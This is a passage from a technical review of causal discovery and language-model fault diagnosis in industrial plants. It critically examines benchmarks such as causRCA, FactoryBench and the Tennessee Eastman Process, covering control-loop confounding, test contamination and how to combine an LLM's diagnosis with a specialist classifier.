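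Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a controller of this kind against a randomly varying disturbance for a million time steps. In the terms of the reactor example, the results were:

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and temperature | Yes | 0.043 |
| Valve and temperature | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
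| Disturbance and valve | No, only through the temperature | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats anything below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero. (The minus sign is a convention, because in his equations the controller's output adds to the disturbance.) The correlation between valve and temperature vanishes because the temperature determines how fast the valve moves, and over a long period a bounded quantity is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. From these data, PC would delete both true links and keep the false one. If nobody measured the disturbance, PC would find no links.

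This violates the faithfulness assumption, and more data doesn't fix the problem. A controller is built to make effects cancel, so the usual defense of the assumption, that exact cancellation is a rare coincidence, doesn't apply.

Time-based methods have a better chance if readings are frequent enough, because the temperature at one moment helps predict the valve's next movement. Kennaway uses a capacitor to show how slow sampling destroys this information. The capacitor's current depends exactly on how fast its voltage changes, but when readings are so far apart that one voltage reading no longer helps predict the next, no statistical measure, including transfer entropy, detects a relationship between the current and the voltage.

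Changing the setpoint on purpose also helps, though only partly. When Kennaway varied it at random, the correlation between the controller's output and the controlled variable rose to 0.72, but the disturbance still appeared unrelated to the variable it was disturbing.

*A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) uses simulated batch plants in which researchers can adjust how tightly a controller holds a variable near its target. As control tightens, the slow part of the disturbance moves from the controlled variable to the valve. The controlled variable still affects product quality, but it varies so little that its effect is hard to detect. Ziletti tested eight methods, and all performed worse when this difficulty was combined with others. The task is still easier than in a real plant, because the valve is never among the candidates,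 so no method can wrongly identify it as a cause.

### Other assumptions that plants break

Cycles are common even without controllers. The Tennessee Eastman Process recycles its unreacted gas, and the plant that Mogensen and colleagues describe circulates helium to cool a particle accelerator. Liu, Lore and colleagues (2018) note in *Root-cause Analysis for Time-series Anomalies via Spatiotemporal Graphical Modeling* that algorithms for cyclic graphs exist but may return inaccurate graphs. Their method does not require an acyclic graph. It records how each pair of variables normally interacts and traces a fault to the variable whose interactions have changed.

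Unmeasured variables can create false arrows in a causal graph. For example, a change in raw-material purity may shift several sensor readings at once, and an algorithm without purity data may identify one of those readings as the cause of the others. *PORCA* (2024) describes the same problem in software systems, where false arrows lead to false alarms.

Delays can hide an effect or reverse the apparent order of events. In Ziletti's simulated plants, an effect begins only after a dead time and then builds up gradually. A Granger test that looks back five minutes will miss an effect that takes ten minutes to appear. Instruments add their own delays. A gas analyser may report a change in composition several minutes late, after a thermometer further downstream has already reacted to it.

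The helium plant shows how much preparation real data need. It has 233 measured variables, typically sampled 14 times a second but at different moments. Mogensen and colleagues averaged the readings over each second before applying a simple Granger test. The test recovered some of the structure the plant's experts had drawn, but they warn that averaging can itself complicate causal discovery.

They also chose three periods of a few days in which operators left the setpoints alone. This matters because pooling data from different operating modes can make unrelated variables look connected, only because they all shifted when the mode changed. An algorithm that is given the times of the mode changes can learn from the shifts much as it would from an experiment.

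Plants have few recordings of any one fault. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LMT*, point out that engineers often stop and repair equipment soon after an alarm, which cuts the record short. Data from normal operation can't fully make up for this, since some causal links appear only under unusual conditions. Even a large collection of incidents can leave gaps. *Graphical Causal Reasoning for Root Cause Analysis in Cloud Networks* (2026) used 25,474 incidents and still missed the known causal effect of hardware packet errors on packet loss, probably for lack of data. It also showed link problems causing hardware errors, when the causation usually runs the other way.

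### Tests on a lathe and on process data

Few industrial datasets come with both a known causal graph and known faults. Mehling, Pieper and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Joint Benchmarking of Automated Root Cause Analysis and Causal Discovery*, published one called causRCA, from a computer-controlled lathe. It contains 170 recordings of normal production and 100 of simulated faults. To simulate the faults, they connected a real controller of the same type as the lathe's to a digital twin and forced sensor readings to wrong values. Experts drew the causal graph, which connects 92 variables and alarms with 104 arrows and includes separate parts for the coolant, hydraulics and measuring probe.

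Mehling and colleagues ran PC, FCI, PCMCI and FGES (a fast version of GES) with default settings and compared the results with the experts' graph. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the experts' arrows that an algorithm found with the share of its own arrows that were correct. PC and FCI gave identical results, scoring 0.29 to 0.40 on the three subsystems and 0.15 on the whole machine. No algorithm exceeded 0.20 on the whole machine. If each missing or superfluous arrow counts as an error, a graph with no arrows would have 104 errors, while PC had 99, FGES 157 and PCMCI 264.

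They then used the graphs for diagnosis. Their method, CausTR, keeps only the variables that, according to the graph, could have caused the active alarms, and ranks them by how recently they changed before the alarm. The table shows how well it found the faulty variables in each subsystem. A score of 1 means all the faulty variables were at the top of the ranking.

| Graph | Coolant | Hydraulics | Probe |
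|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by experts | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Estimated by PC or FCI | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Estimated by PCMCI | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Estimated by FGES | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| None (timing only) | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

In the table, the best learned graph averages 0.57, slightly less than the 0.60 for timing alone, and the other two are clearly worse than no graph. These results don't support Mehling and colleagues' conclusion that even imperfect learned graphs significantly improve diagnosis. The study does show that a good graph helps, since the experts' graph raised the score on the whole machine from 0.24 to 0.77. Better settings might improve the algorithms, but as tested they did worst on the whole machine, where a graph would have been most useful.

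Tao, Huang and Xiao (2026), in *MATERO-RCA*, examined how wrong arrows in a causal graph affect diagnosis. Their method searches for the smallest set of faults that would explain the alarms. It treats each fault as either a change in the recorded value alone, as with a biased sensor, or a change that also spreads physically. With the experts' graph, it found exactly the right set for all 100 lathe faults. On a simulated system of four water tanks, it did so in 91.4% of cases. They then removed three of the 22 arrows between the tank system's process variables, in ten different random versions, and the average fell to 88.0%. In all 12 additional errors, the method identified the variable just downstream of a missing arrow instead of the true cause. Extra arrows mostly led it to add healthy variables to the right answer. These losses are modest, but the damaged graphs were still far more accurate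 than any graph the algorithms estimated for the lathe.

Results on the Tennessee Eastman Process are harder to interpret. *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025) found that several neural-network methods came close to the true graph, while two others added many false links and one missed many true ones. So the choice of algorithm alone can determine whether the graph has few links or many.

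*Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) applied PC and FCI to ten of the plant's variables. It reports a strong causal role for the reactor's cooling-water valve and suggests using this finding to improve control. The reactor example is a reason for caution, because a valve that compensates for disturbances will look important whether or not it starts any. PC also placed the stripper's outflow at the start of a causal chain leading to the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. That flow is the product leaving the plant, so it would most plausibly affect the reactor through the control system.

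### Ranking causes without a graph

A plant might do without a causal graph if an estimated one doesn't help. BARO, a method from cloud computing, ranks variables by how far they moved from their pre-alarm values. It averaged 0.75 on the lathe's subsystems, almost as good as CausTR with the experts' graph, but fell to 0.09 on the whole machine. A simple ranking can work well if engineers have already narrowed down the possible causes, but among 92 variables too many unrelated ones happen to change.

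Tao and colleagues limited every method they tested to variables that, according to the experts' graph, could have caused the alarms. With this restriction, BARO ranked a true root cause first for 87 of the 100 faults on the whole machine. The two studies use different measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the shorter list of candidate variables probably explains much of the improvement.

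The lathe is also a favourable case because most of its signals are on/off states and the researchers created each fault by changing the reading that the method had to find. In the reactor example, BARO would choose the valve.

Such rankings can fail because the root cause does not always have the largest anomaly, a problem that *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (Pham, 2026) addresses in software. If one service calls another k times per request, a delay in the called service becomes k times as long in the caller, and it can still look √k times as unusual after correction for normal variation. Pham therefore separates a component's internal properties, such as processor and memory use, from external ones that other components can observe, such as response time. The method, CIE, adds the component's largest internal anomaly to its largest external one. A faulty service should show both kinds,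 while a service affected only by another's fault should show just the external kind.

On 735 failures in three cloud applications, CIE ranked the right component first in 68% of cases, averaged over 11 fault types. This was a relative improvement of 21% over the best of twelve other methods. A diagnosis took 8 milliseconds.

Pham proves that a stricter version of the score ranks the root cause first if several conditions hold. The faulty component must have at least one internal and one external measurement, and both must react clearly to the fault. There must be no unmeasured common cause. External properties must not influence internal ones, and one component must not directly change the internal state of another. The last two conditions already fail in about a third of the cloud cases.

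In a chemical plant, they would fail almost everywhere, because hot liquid from one vessel changes the temperature inside the next, and a controller moves a valve in response to measurements from elsewhere. If an engineer labelled the valve position as an internal property of the cooling system, CIE would detect an internal anomaly there and wrongly identify the cooling system as the root cause when the actual cause was a warm feed. The method may be more useful for a plant's computers and networks than for its vessels.

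### CausalTrace and the stability of an arrow

*CausalTrace*, published in October 2025, adds causal discovery to an agent that operators can question in ordinary language. Llama 3 70B writes the answers from a prompt that includes the estimated causal effects. The agent runs on the Future Factories rocket-assembly line. LiNGAM produced 20 arrows among eight variables, connecting most of the 28 possible pairs. DiffAN, a neural-network method, produced 15, so at least five of LiNGAM's arrows are missing from DiffAN's graph.

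To remove unreliable arrows, the agent uses the bootstrap. It repeatedly draws a new sample from the recorded data, with replacement, and estimates the graph again. From the standard deviation σ of an arrow's strength across these samples, it calculates

s = 1/(1 + σ)

and keeps the arrow if s is at least 0.6. The accompanying text describes the score as a measure of how often an arrow appears, but the published algorithm uses only the spread of its strength. An arrow that turned up in three samples out of a hundred, with nearly the same strength each time, would score close to 1. So would an arrow whose strength was always close to zero. Unless the software standardises the data first, the score also depends on the units of measurement.

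A better formula would fix these defects but not the main limitation. The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with another sample from the same plant, operated in the same way. It therefore can't reveal errors that recur in every sample, such as those from an unmeasured common cause or a control loop that hides a disturbance. Kennaway's correlation of −0.999 between two variables with no direct link changed only in the third decimal place from run to run. An arrow that varied so little would score about 0.999. Drawing individual rows from a recording also ignores the similarity of neighbouring readings, which can make an arrow look more stable than it is.

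*CausalTrace* includes another check it calls counterfactual. For an arrow from A to B, the check compares the average of B when A is low with the average of B when A is high, and tests whether the difference matches the prediction. Nobody changes A, so a correlation due to a common cause can also pass.

To rank causes, the agent combines the graph with tolerance ranges that experts set for each sensor. The ranges depend on which of its 21 states the assembly cycle is in. This makes sense because a gripper position that is normal during one movement may be wrong during the next. The ranking scored 94% for agreement with the causes that experts had listed, on a measure similar to the one used for the lathe. A ranking based on correlations scored 44%.

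The published comparison has no version that keeps the tolerance ranges and drops the causal graph, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the graph. The experts' ranges may account for most of it. The anomalies were also cases where a rocket part, such as the nose, was missing. A sensor can detect a missing part but can't cause it to be missing, so the 94% probably shows that the agent points to relevant sensors. It is weak evidence that the agent can trace a disturbance through a process.

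### Asking a language model for the arrows

A language model may provide causal knowledge that the data don't contain. For example, its training text may cover how a blocked feed lowers the pressure downstream, even if this plant has never had one. The model may also settle directions that PC leaves open, since variable names such as "pump speed" and "flow" suggest a causal order that the correlations can't provide. Xiao and colleagues review several methods that treat language models as imperfect experts and use the data to correct their suggestions.

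Their own method, LMT, works with alarm records. A language model reads the text of each alarm, without its time, and scores how much it sounds like a cause and how much like an effect. From these scores, the software calculates a prior probability for each arrow between groups of similar alarms. It then checks the times. The rate of alarms in group b is

λ_b(t) = μ_b + Σ G_ab β_ab exp(−β_ab(t − tₘ))

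where μ_b is the background rate and the sum runs over all earlier alarms, each at a time tₘ and in some group a. G_ab is the strength of the arrow from a to b, and β_ab determines how quickly the effect fades. The method looks for the graph that best fits both the wording and the timing.

Xiao and colleagues tested causal discovery on simulated alarms from a chemical plant. The table shows the share of true causal links that each approach found among 500 alarms.

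| Method | 5 groups | 8 groups | 16 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and timing (LMT) | 94% | 89% | 65% |
| Timing only | 45% | 44% | 37% |
| Asking a language model directly | 5% | 4% | 1% |

The test behind the combination's impressive-looking results has several weaknesses. The researchers drew the true graphs at random, so a model that proposed sensible chemistry could be marked wrong for it. The model they queried directly is from 2024 and is far behind current ones. With 1,000 alarms instead of 500, LMT found fewer of the true arrows for every number of groups, which is odd for a method that learns from data. The results for 16 groups also don't fit the stated design, which should produce about 60 true arrows. A method that finds 1% of them should make at least 59 errors, but the paper reports about 20.

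The main argument against using language models is that they may repeat textbook associations. Xiao and colleagues warn that a model can mistake the order in which things are usually described for a causal order. In a plant, even a correct textbook relationship can be misleading. More cooling water lowers a reactor's temperature, but whether the temperature also moves the valve depends on how engineers configured the controller and whether an operator has switched it to manual. A general model lacks this information unless someone provides it. If the same model later explains the diagnosis, it will probably agree with the causal links it proposed, but that agreement adds no independent evidence.

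Success on the Tennessee Eastman Process may come partly from memory, as in FaultExplainer's test without the list of causes. *DMCD* (2026) combines the meaning of variable descriptions with statistical tests and uses this process as one of its datasets. It keeps the variables' original tags and takes the "true" graph from a published description of the plant. A fairer test would use an unpublished plant, with its actual loops and modifications.

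For now, engineers should treat a language model's cause-and-effect links as suggestions to test. They can rule out some of them using plant drawings and expert rules like those Shyalika and colleagues built into CausalPulse. Where it is safe, they can test others by making a small change to a setpoint or valve, switching the controller to manual if its corrections would hide the effect.

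## How often do language models name the right cause?

Published success rates range from 14% for faults in industrial robot arms to 94% for faults in a simulated electric car. A model diagnosing the robot arms had to interpret the signals and describe the cause in its own words, while a model diagnosing the car chose among three possible locations and started from a calculated ranking. Differences like these probably account for more of the spread than the choice of language model.

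### Raw readings or summary statistics

In *Exploring LLM-Based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis*, Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues at Hitachi (2025) compared several ways of presenting sensor readings as text to a language model. They simulated ten days of a building's cooling system, with hourly readings from nine sensors, and added refrigerant leaks, compressor faults and blocked filters, which sometimes overlapped. At each hour, GPT-4o or the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano received the last 24 to 48 hours of data and classified the latest hour as normal or abnormal. The data came as a table of raw readings, as summary statistics (minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, median, quartiles and trend), or as both.

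Lee and colleagues ranked the results by the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of alarms that were right and recall the share of abnormal hours that the model caught. GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.84 with statistics and 0.79 to 0.81 with raw readings alone, and Lee and colleagues concluded that summarising the data helps.

The statistics made the model raise more alarms, but there is no sign that they helped it tell normal hours from abnormal ones. About 73% of the hours in the test were abnormal, so a program that raised the alarm every hour would have a precision of 0.73, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.84. The best version of the model also had an F1 score of 0.84. The baseline, a simple statistical rule, scored 0.85, and it must have flagged practically every hour, because its accuracy equalled its precision while its recall was 1.00.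 The version of the model with the lowest F1 score, which used only raw readings, had the highest precision (0.75).

The same problem affects the finding that 36 hours of history work better than 24. A longer window leaves more of the recording's early hours out of the test. If most of those hours were normal, the share of abnormal hours in the test rises, which raises the score.

GPT-4.1-nano raised a false alarm when it classified an airflow of 1,000 as extreme, although its explanation included the fact that earlier data had reached the same value. The error shows that the models lacked an engineer's knowledge that this much air is to be expected on a hot afternoon.

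### One model or several

Lee and colleagues also tested whether language models could identify which of the three faults were present, using either one model for all three or a separate model for each. The prompt described how each fault affects the readings, and these descriptions matched the simulator's equations. A refrigerant leak, for example, lowers the suction pressure and cooling output and raises the compressor's power use and the supply air temperature.

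| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, three models | 0.46–0.48 | 0.94–0.95 | 0.59 | 0.55–0.56 |
| GPT-4o, one model | 0.47–0.49 | 0.71–0.76 | 0.56–0.58 | 0.67–0.69 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, three models | 0.28–0.29 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.28–0.29 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, one model | 0.33–0.37 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.32–0.36 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Fixed rules | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Answering "present" every time | 0.29 | 1.00 | about 0.45 | 0.29 |

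The last row is derived from the rules' accuracy. The rules never named a fault and were still right 71% of the time, so each fault was present in about 29% of cases on average. Three copies of GPT-4.1-nano did no better than answering "present" every time. GPT-4o did better, but about half of the faults it named weren't there, even though the prompt specified what to look for. Splitting the work among three models caught more faults but also produced many more false alarms, so a plant with few technicians might well prefer the single model.

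The rules were a weak baseline. For instance, they named a leak only if four readings were all at least one standard deviation from normal in the right direction. The outdoor temperature follows a daily cycle, which probably made the normal standard deviations so large that the readings never met this condition.

Giving the models feedback didn't help much either. In a separate 20-day simulation with recurring filter blockages, Lee and colleagues added the correct answers from earlier cycles to each new prompt. Accuracy fell at first, and most versions kept reporting faults during a long fault-free stretch. GPT-4o with raw readings recovered to 100% accuracy during that stretch but missed the next blockage.

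Several models can also debate one question. Huang, Shah and colleagues tried this at the energy company GE Vernova with five copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, as described in *Physics and Data Collaborative Root Cause Analysis* (2024). One neural network predicted each reading and flagged large errors, and a second estimated which variables accounted for them. The language models then ranked the resulting shortlist. From the second round on, each model voted for the best ranking from the previous round, but could vote for its own only if another model had proposed the same one. The debate ended when most of the models agreed.

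On 12 faults of the Tennessee Eastman Process, the debate among language models ranked the accepted cause at an average position of 1.09 among 52 variables. The neural networks alone averaged 1.99, and a random ordering would average 26.5. The debate also did better than a single language model and a version in which one model judged the others' answers. But the neural networks had already ranked the accepted cause first for half of the faults, and three faults account for most of the improvement. The largest gain, from position 6.0 to 1.7, was for a change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water.

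The study's choice of correct variables is also debatable. For the loss of feed A, the correct answer was the valve on that feed, but in the simulation the supply fails, so a method could get a full score for naming a healthy valve. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now several generations old, and the study is mainly of historical interest as an early case of language models re-ranking a specialist's output.

### When specialists do most of the work

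*A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a Tennessee Eastman test in which neural networks, rather than the language model, interpret the sensor data. An operator asks for the fault type of a numbered sample, and the language model calls a neural network that returns a probability for each fault. If the highest probability is at least 95%, the language model reports that fault. Otherwise, it must call an ensemble of networks and report the alternatives as well.

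Liang and Sin tested ten language models from the 2024–2025 generation, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on 100 samples covering up to 21 fault types. The neural network was uncertain about half of the samples. The best models scored about 0.83, while picking one fault at random would score about 0.05. Even models that always called the right tool scored no higher than 0.83, which Liang and Sin attribute to the networks. On difficult faults, the single network was right 68% of the time and the ensemble 74%.

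The 0.83 includes half marks for answers that mentioned the true fault only as an alternative, so the share of correct diagnoses may be lower. Out of 100 answers, it could mean 83 correct and 17 wrong, or 66 correct and 34 with half marks. In the example Liang and Sin print, Gemini 2.5 Flash named fault 15 with about 30% confidence and listed faults 21 and 9 as alternatives. It received half a mark, so fault 15 was wrong, but another language model still gave the report 5 out of 5 for quality. That rating is defensible because the report was open about its uncertainty, but it means a high quality score is little evidence of a correct diagnosis.

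The highest figures come from car testing. Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause Analysis*, used a rig on which control hardware drives a simulated vehicle in real time. They scaled one signal at a time by a constant factor, and the language model had to identify which one. The petrol car had five possible fault locations and the electric car had three, so guessing would be right 20% and 33% of the time.

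Here too, the prompt contained the results of software analysis instead of the raw recordings. The software compared each signal with a fault-free run to calculate how far it deviated and when the deviation began. It also looked up similar past cases and used a graph of the car's components to rank the candidates. The best models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, named the right location in 90% of time windows for the petrol car and 94% for the electric car. In a further test on 60 windows from the petrol car, Gemma was right in 83%. Taking a vote across the windows of each recording gave the right answer for all 13 recordings.

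Thirteen out of thirteen is limited evidence of accuracy, because a method with a true success rate of 79% would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The faults were also easy to see. In one case, the engine speed had an abnormality score of 20 and the next signal had 4.5. The main results compare five language models with one another but not with the ranking in their prompts, so it is unclear what the language model added. The electric car result is more encouraging. The car had only one recording per fault, and Ouarrad and colleagues removed the recording under test from the library of past cases, so the model had no earlier example of the same fault. It still got 17 of 18 windows right, presumably because of the component graph.

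### Robot arms without a list of causes

*FactoryBench* (2026) removes most of this help. Its 69,691 questions concern about 15,000 recordings of real robot arms moving objects, driving screws or inserting pegs. Researchers caused the faults deliberately, and the main dataset includes 27 kinds. Six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered a balanced set of 3,000 questions.

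The first three levels of questions cover what the machine is doing, what will follow an event, and what would have happened under other conditions. Scores are corrected for guessing, so that 0 means chance and 100 means perfect. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 11.8 on reading the machine's current state, and four of the six models did worse than a simple baseline of linear regression and random choice. The signals did contain the answers, since a robotics expert using ordinary software but no language model got 96% on a sample of these questions. The best model got 71% on the same sample before correction for guessing.

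On the fourth level, the model must use the signals and a description of the machine to name the root cause and explain how to fix it, or to suggest better settings. GPT-5.1 led with an average score of 21.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came fourth with 15.9%. On the 143 troubleshooting questions, 14% of GPT-5.1's answers were fully right, 10% partly right and 76% wrong. GPT-5.1 did best on misaligned pegs and collisions with rigid objects, which cause a sudden jump in force or speed. It scored zero on missing screws, an unstable platform and several other faults that cause no such jump. It recognised only 14% of the fault-free recordings as normal.

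These scores partly reflect what the model knew about a particular manufacturer. The reference answers come from error manuals and expert-written repair procedures, so a sensible repair that differs from the manual may lose marks. There is no human score for this level, and a good technician without the manual might also score well below 100%. However, GPT-5.1 never identified a missing screw, a fault that should not require obscure documentation to recognize.

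### Tests of maintenance knowledge

Two other benchmarks often come up in discussions of industrial agents, but neither measures how often a model finds the cause of a disturbance. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated maintenance environment built at IBM, with sensor data, four specialised agents and more than 140 human-written questions. The tasks include condition monitoring and maintenance scheduling. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), the benchmark has since grown to 467 scenarios. GPT-4 completed 91 of 139 scenarios (65%), and GPT-4.1, the best model on the KDD 2026 leaderboard, also completed about 65%. Many of the failures involved counting items across documents or combining data from several sources. Without these skills an agent will struggle in a real investigation, but it can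 have them and still name the wrong cause.

*FailureSensorIQ* (2025) tests background knowledge with multiple-choice questions based on tables in ISO standards. The model typically has to pick the sensor that would reveal a certain failure in a gas turbine, or the failure that an unusual reading suggests. *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) describes a set of 2,667 questions with one right answer each, along with versions that rename the answer options or reword the question, which should not affect the answer a competent model chooses. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) adds shuffled options and questions with several right answers. No question contains data from a machine that has failed, so a perfect score would show only that a model can identify the symptoms to expect.

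Comparisons with people can be equally hard to interpret. *Intelligent Fault Diagnosis for CNC Through the Integration of Large Language Models* reports that a language model with a knowledge graph of computer-controlled machine tools outperformed engineers with two years' experience. The researchers built the benchmark themselves, and two years is not much experience for a diagnostician.

Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025) based some of the questions in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks* on a real plant that applies polyurethane foam to glass. They asked each question several times and counted only the worst answer. GPT-4o scored 0.95 out of 1 on questions about how a change in one module affects others that it isn't directly connected to, and three models small enough to run on local workstations scored 0.65 to 0.70. That gap matters for plants where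 data must stay on site, although newer local models may have narrowed it. These questions, too, test whether a model understands a description of the plant, not whether it can diagnose a recorded fault.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table puts the diagnostic results side by side.

| Study | Best model | What it received | Possible answers | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
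| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4o | Readings, statistics, fault descriptions | 3 faults, in any combination | F1 of 0.59 | About 0.45 |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Shortlist from neural networks | Up to 52 variables | Average position 1.09 | 26.5 |
| Liang and Sin | Several commercial models | Fault probabilities | 21 faults | 0.83, with half marks | About 0.05 |
| Ouarrad and colleagues, petrol car | Gemma 3, Qwen3 | Deviations, past cases, ranking | 5 locations | 90% | 20% |
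| Ouarrad and colleagues, electric car | Gemma 3, Qwen3 | Deviations, past cases, ranking | 3 locations | 94% | 33% |
| *FactoryBench*, troubleshooting | GPT-5.1 | Signals, machine description | Open | 14% fully right | No fixed level |

The right-hand column corrects for the higher odds of a lucky guess when a model chooses from a list of candidate causes, but not for the hints the list provides. A model that would never have proposed a sticking condenser valve unprompted may recognise the signs once the valve is on the list. In an operating plant, someone has to write that list, and it may omit the actual fault.

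Most of the tests also used faults that the system had been trained on or told about in the prompt. Liang and Sin trained and tested their networks on the same 21 fault types. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 50 faulty recordings of each type, and when they used only 30, their average position worsened from 1.09 to 1.55. Lee and colleagues wrote the signs of each fault into the prompt. Khan and colleagues called it an open question whether language models can work out the causes of unseen faults, and these later results don't settle it. *FactoryBench* gives the model no examples, but its faults come from a fixed catalogue and occur suddenly and one at a time, whereas real industrial faults often develop slowly and in combination.

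The studies also differ in how they grade answers. In Liang and Sin's test and on the fourth level of *FactoryBench*, language models marked the answers. Checking a fault number against a known label is easy for a current model, so the accuracy marks are probably sound. Deciding whether a free-form repair plan deserves half a mark is harder, so *FactoryBench* uses the median of three judges. How repeated attempts are scored can matter just as much. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five attempts right only 59% of the time. Under the rule Heesch and colleagues used, the same model would therefore score much lower than under ordinary averaging.

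### The most familiar plant in the literature

Contamination, where the test material is already in the model's training text, is a particular risk with the Tennessee Eastman Process because thousands of pages describe this plant. *Integrated Diagnostic Framework for Process and Sensor Faults in Chemical Industry*, for example, lists all 21 faults by number and states that the fault in each standard test recording starts at sample 160 of 960. A model that recognises the dataset could produce the possible causes, their usual symptoms and the time of onset from its training, before it receives any data.

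Huang and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-Turbo's training data included papers and discussions about the process. They present this as a strength, and it is one for someone who only wants to diagnose this plant. But a new plant has no such literature, so their result doesn't show how well the same debate would perform there.

Some prior knowledge is legitimate, since an engineer would also bring general knowledge of chemical processes and study the piping and instrumentation diagram before diagnosing a fault. Prior knowledge becomes a problem when the model has read what fault 4 does to this particular reactor. Keeping the original variable names in test prompts, as Kim did in a test with six possible answers, can make recognition easier.

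Contamination affects some Tennessee Eastman results more than others. Liang and Sin's language models received probabilities from a neural network, so they could make little use of memorized information about the plant. The risk is greatest when the language model must infer the cause from symptoms, as in FaultExplainer.

Researchers could measure the effect of familiarity by renaming the variables, rearranging the units or programming new faults, and seeing how far the score drops. *FactoryBench* includes a related check that replaces the recording with noise to find questions a model can answer from the wording alone. If a model still beat chance on the Tennessee Eastman Process with noise instead of data, it would be using the prompt or its memory. Lee and colleagues avoided most of the problem by writing their own simulator. The low scores on that simulator and on *FactoryBench* are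 consistent with familiarity helping on the older Tennessee Eastman benchmark, but they don't prove it, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

### What seems to help

The best-supported advice is to let ordinary software do the arithmetic. *FactoryBench* gave GPT-5.1 four tools: a program for calculations, signal statistics, a forecaster and a search function for manuals. The score rose by about 20 percentage points on questions about the machine's state that used the calculation program. The forecaster lowered the score by 10.5 points on questions about hypothetical events, mostly because the agent copied the forecasts without checking whether they were better than its own estimates. Tools help when they calculate something the model can't read off reliably, but they can hurt when they replace a judgment the model would have made better. Overall, the agent with tools scored 2.9 points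 lower than GPT-5.1 alone, which could be chance.

Scores also tend to be high when there is a strong specialist, when the list of candidates is short, and when the fault causes a large, sudden change in one signal. Knowledge of how the plant's parts are connected probably helps, as in the electric car, but none of these studies isolates its effect. The evidence for using several models is mixed. It led to a small gain in Huang and colleagues' debate but many extra false alarms in Lee and colleagues' cooling system.

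Better language models should raise the scores further. In the cooling system, GPT-4o was clearly better than GPT-4.1-nano at naming faults. None of these tests included a model released in the second half of 2026, so the lowest scores may already be out of date, especially where the model had to reason without a specialist. A stronger model would make less difference in a system like Liang and Sin's, where the neural networks limit the scores.

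None of these studies checked a language model's diagnoses of real disturbances in an operating chemical plant, refinery or power station against the repair crew's findings. The closest result comes from Shyalika and colleagues, who found 44% agreement with hand-made lists on the Bosch production line, but the language model did not rank the causes itself.

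## Should the model decide, combine diagnoses or only explain them?

Most of the high scores for diagnosing faults came from systems in which a conventional diagnostic model, or specialist, did much of the diagnosis. A plant that already has a good specialist can have a language model make its own diagnosis, combine that diagnosis with the specialist's, or only explain the specialist's. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how well language models perform these roles.

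### A test of combining diagnoses

The main test in Kim's study used 150 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman Process, 25 from each of six classes. The classes were normal operation and five faults: a change in feed composition, a change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, a loss of feed A, a slow drift in the reaction rates, and a sticking valve for the condenser's cooling water. Kim tested seven language models, which were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen 3.8. For each run, the models received a numerical summary of 52 variables and definitions of the six classes. The specialist was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which Kim had trained on 300 other runs.

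Each model diagnosed every run three times. The first call contained only the evidence. The second repeated the same prompt, because a model's answer can change even when the prompt doesn't, and such a change shouldn't count as an effect of advice. The third added the specialist's diagnosis. Kim fixed this procedure before running the test.

The language models were right in 64.67% of cases on their own and in 77.43% with the specialist's diagnosis, a gain of 12.8 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 15.9). But the specialist alone was right in 83.33% of cases, 5.9 points more than the combination (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0), so on this test a plant would have done better using the specialist alone.

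Seven models and 150 runs make 1,050 cases, and the table sorts them by who was right before the two diagnoses were combined.

| Right on its own | Cases | Combined answer right | Combined answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Only the specialist | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the language model | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |
| Total | 1,050 | 813 | 237 |

The specialist was right in 875 cases. Combining diagnoses led to wrong answers in 149 of these and right answers in 87 others, a net loss of 62 correct cases, or 5.9 points.

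In the 140 cases in the second row, which Kim calls missed corrections, the specialist was right, but the language model was wrong on its own and the combined answer stayed wrong. The 15 cases in the third row are harmful acceptances, in which the language model was right on its own, but the specialist was wrong and the combined answer became wrong. In 14 of these, the combined answer was the specialist's wrong label. The repeat call never produced that label in such cases, so the specialist's advice must have caused the change.

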